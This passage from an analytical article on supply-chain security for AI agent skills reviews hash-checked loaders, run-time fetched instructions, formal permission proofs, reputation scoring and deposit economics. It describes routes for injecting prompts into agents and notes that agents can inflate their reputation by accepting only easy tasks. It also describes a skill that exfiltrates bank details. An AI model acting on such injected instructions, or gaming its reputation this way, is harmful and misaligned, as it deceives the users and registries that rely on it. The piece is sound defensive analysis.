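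The provider could hide unapproved skill folders from the agent, but an attacker can put the same instructions in a file with another name. Blocking every text file would make a coding agent useless. A mandatory loader therefore works best for skills that users install deliberately, and the agent still needs defences against ordinary prompt injection for text it finds elsewhere.

### Instructions fetched after loading

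SIGIL's guarantee doesn't cover instructions that an approved skill fetches at run time. AIR's landing-page skill would pass the hash check every day because only the web page changed. The paper's category for changes after approval covers edits to the published skill, but not edits to pages it links to.

SIGIL could still stop some of these attacks. An auditor might reject a skill for relying on an outside page, or the user might refuse it network access. But the paper sets no rule against outside instructions, and a travel-claims skill may have a good reason to use the web. An unpinned software package that the skill's script downloads leaves the same gap.

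*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) builds on SIGIL to cover the packages a skill depends on. Its system, ClosureBound, checks after loading whether the code in use, including all its dependencies, is the code that was approved. This should catch a package that changed after approval. Live web pages are harder to check this way because some of them have to change.

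### What a formal proof can guarantee

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* presents SkillFortify, a tool by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj that tries to prove that a skill stays within its declared permissions. It covers eight types of resource, including files, the network and the shell, and ranks access to each as none, read, write or admin.

The tool extracts the commands, web addresses, environment variables and code blocks from a skill, then works out the highest level of access they could need. If I(r) is the inferred level for resource r, and D(r) is the declared level, the skill passes when

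I(r) ≤ D(r) for every resource r

Suppose the travel-claims skill declares read access to the network, but one of its commands sends data to a website. SkillFortify infers write access and reports a violation. If a skill passes, the proof shows that no operation the tool extracted can exceed the declared access D(r), because the operation's actual access is at most the inferred access I(r), which is at most D(r).

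The proof holds only if the tool extracts every relevant operation. It doesn't cover a command that a script assembles while running, a web address read from another file, or code downloaded later. It also doesn't cover how a model interprets the written instructions, which is where much of the danger in a skill lies. Like SkillGuard's network permission, the levels don't distinguish one website from another.

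Registries would also have to require a declaration, since the skill format doesn't. The current version only analyses skills before installation, so it wouldn't block a forbidden action at run time. The paper describes run-time blocking as future work.

On a benchmark of 540 generated skills, the tool caught 250 of 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 benign ones. Pattern matching alone caught the same 250, so this result isn't evidence that the proof method detects more attacks. The paper openly states this and the limits of the proof, but the *SkillFortify* page on PyPI promises "mathematical proof that your skills are safe".

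Like other lockfiles, SkillFortify's records versions and hashes, in this case for each installed skill and every skill it depends on. It also records the permissions that the user's policy allows. To create the lockfile, the tool searches for a set of versions that work together without exceeding those permissions. This took a median of 27 milliseconds for 1,000 skills.

The installer compares each skill with its recorded hash, but it would miss a later edit on the user's disk unless somebody ran the check again. SIGIL's loader, by contrast, checks the skill when the agent loads it. The lockfile can also pin only the dependencies it lists, so it may miss a skill mentioned only in the text of SKILL.md.

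### Reputation and vouching

When neither an audit nor a proof covers everything an extension might do, users can also consider how the publisher's earlier extensions behaved. Even a pseudonymous publisher can build trust this way over time.

A buyer who can't tell good sellers from bad ones tends to give them all the same average level of trust. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this argument from economics to agents that advertise their abilities. Honest skill publishers have a similar problem, since anyone can copy their claims. A long track record helps them stand out because it takes time to build.

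But a good record on one kind of task may be weak evidence about another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Similarly, a publisher could release 20 harmless text-formatting skills before offering one that handles cryptocurrency. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) proposes a separate score for each type of task, based on results that software can check instead of on other agents' opinions. Such scores measure competence well but honesty less well, because a skill can fill in a form perfectly while copying the user's bank details.

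SkillFortify combines several kinds of evidence into one score between 0 and 1. By default, the publisher's identity and the analysis of the skill's behaviour each count for 30%, while community use and past security problems each count for 20%. Suppose an anonymous author publishes an unsigned skill that nobody has used. It gets nothing for identity or community use, but a clean analysis adds 0.3. If an empty history counts as clean, it adds another 0.2, and the total of 0.5 is enough for the label "community verified". The label would be false, and the example shows that a single score can hide the lack of the evidence a user is looking for.

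The score also halves after about 69 days without an update, and each update triggers a fresh calculation. This suits software that needs regular security fixes, but it penalises the author of a short skill that only formats text for leaving finished work alone. Updating also restores a publisher's score just when users have the least experience of the new version.

Vouching lets a new publisher rely on the reputation of people with a track record, but each extra endorsement in a chain adds another chance of error. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* calculates that three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time, produce a correct result only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The same arithmetic applies to three endorsers if their mistakes are independent and each judgement has to be right. It doesn't apply if one attacker poses as all three, which could happen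 with an isnad chain.

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements of public agent registries on three blockchains, where agents can leave feedback about one another. On the three blockchains, 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers were flagged as possible members of coordinated campaigns because their accounts had first received money from a shared source. This isn't proof, since unrelated people may use the same exchange. But the registries were easy to manipulate, because a single top rating could lift a typical agent above a trust threshold of 90.

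### When an attack is worth more than a good name

Suppose a publisher's skills bring in $500 a month in consulting work, and the publisher expects this to continue for two years. The good name is then worth about $12,000. The registry also holds a $3,000 deposit, which the publisher forfeits if anyone proves that a skill is malicious. A purely self-interested publisher attacks when

G > p × (F + B)

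G is the gain from the attack, p is the chance of being caught and penalised, F is the future income at stake, and B is the deposit, or bond. If an attack yields $40 per user on average, the choice depends on how many users the publisher has.

| Users | Gain from an attack | If the publisher is sure to be caught (expected loss $15,000) | If the chance is one in two (expected loss $7,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
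| 100 | $4,000 | Stays honest | Stays honest |
| 250 | $10,000 | Stays honest | Attacks |
| 500 | $20,000 | Attacks | Attacks |

Years of good behaviour therefore don't guarantee that the next update will be safe. A good record attracts users, and more users make an attack more profitable. To deter the publisher with 500 users when the chance of being caught is one in two, the registry would have to require a deposit of at least $28,000. Few people who write skills in their spare time could afford that. Many publishers are honest for reasons other than money, but a registry can't tell in advance which ones.

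The deterrent is even weaker if a publisher who is caught can return under another name. If rebuilding the business takes three months, being caught costs only $1,500 in income plus the deposit. An attack is then profitable with 113 or more users, even if the publisher is certain to be caught. A deposit has an advantage over reputation because every new identity requires another deposit. The registry must also hold the money long enough for someone to discover the attack, which took three weeks with the fake Paperclip skills.

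Endorsers can put down deposits too. If three people each stake $1,000 on a publisher, an attack has to earn another $3,000 before the group profits, even if they are all working together. Three endorsements from free accounts would not raise that amount. But no deposit deters a thief who takes over an honest publisher's account, because the thief gets the proceeds and the publisher loses the deposit.

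SIGIL doesn't require publishers to put down a deposit of this kind. They pay a fee for the audit, and only the auditors risk money on whether a skill is safe. Sellers of paid skills put down a bond, but it covers only failure to deliver the key that unlocks the skill. Adding a deposit against harm would require someone to decide disputed cases. Deciding would be fairly easy for a password stealer and much harder for a skill like money-radar, whose recommendations earned its publisher commissions.

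Registries and users can also reduce the gain from an attack. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a system where less trusted agents face spending limits and close oversight, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. That saves effort, but it removes the limits from the agents that could profit most by abusing trust. A firm limit of $50 a day makes a payment skill a less attractive target, however good its publisher's record, and still applies if somebody steals the publisher's key.
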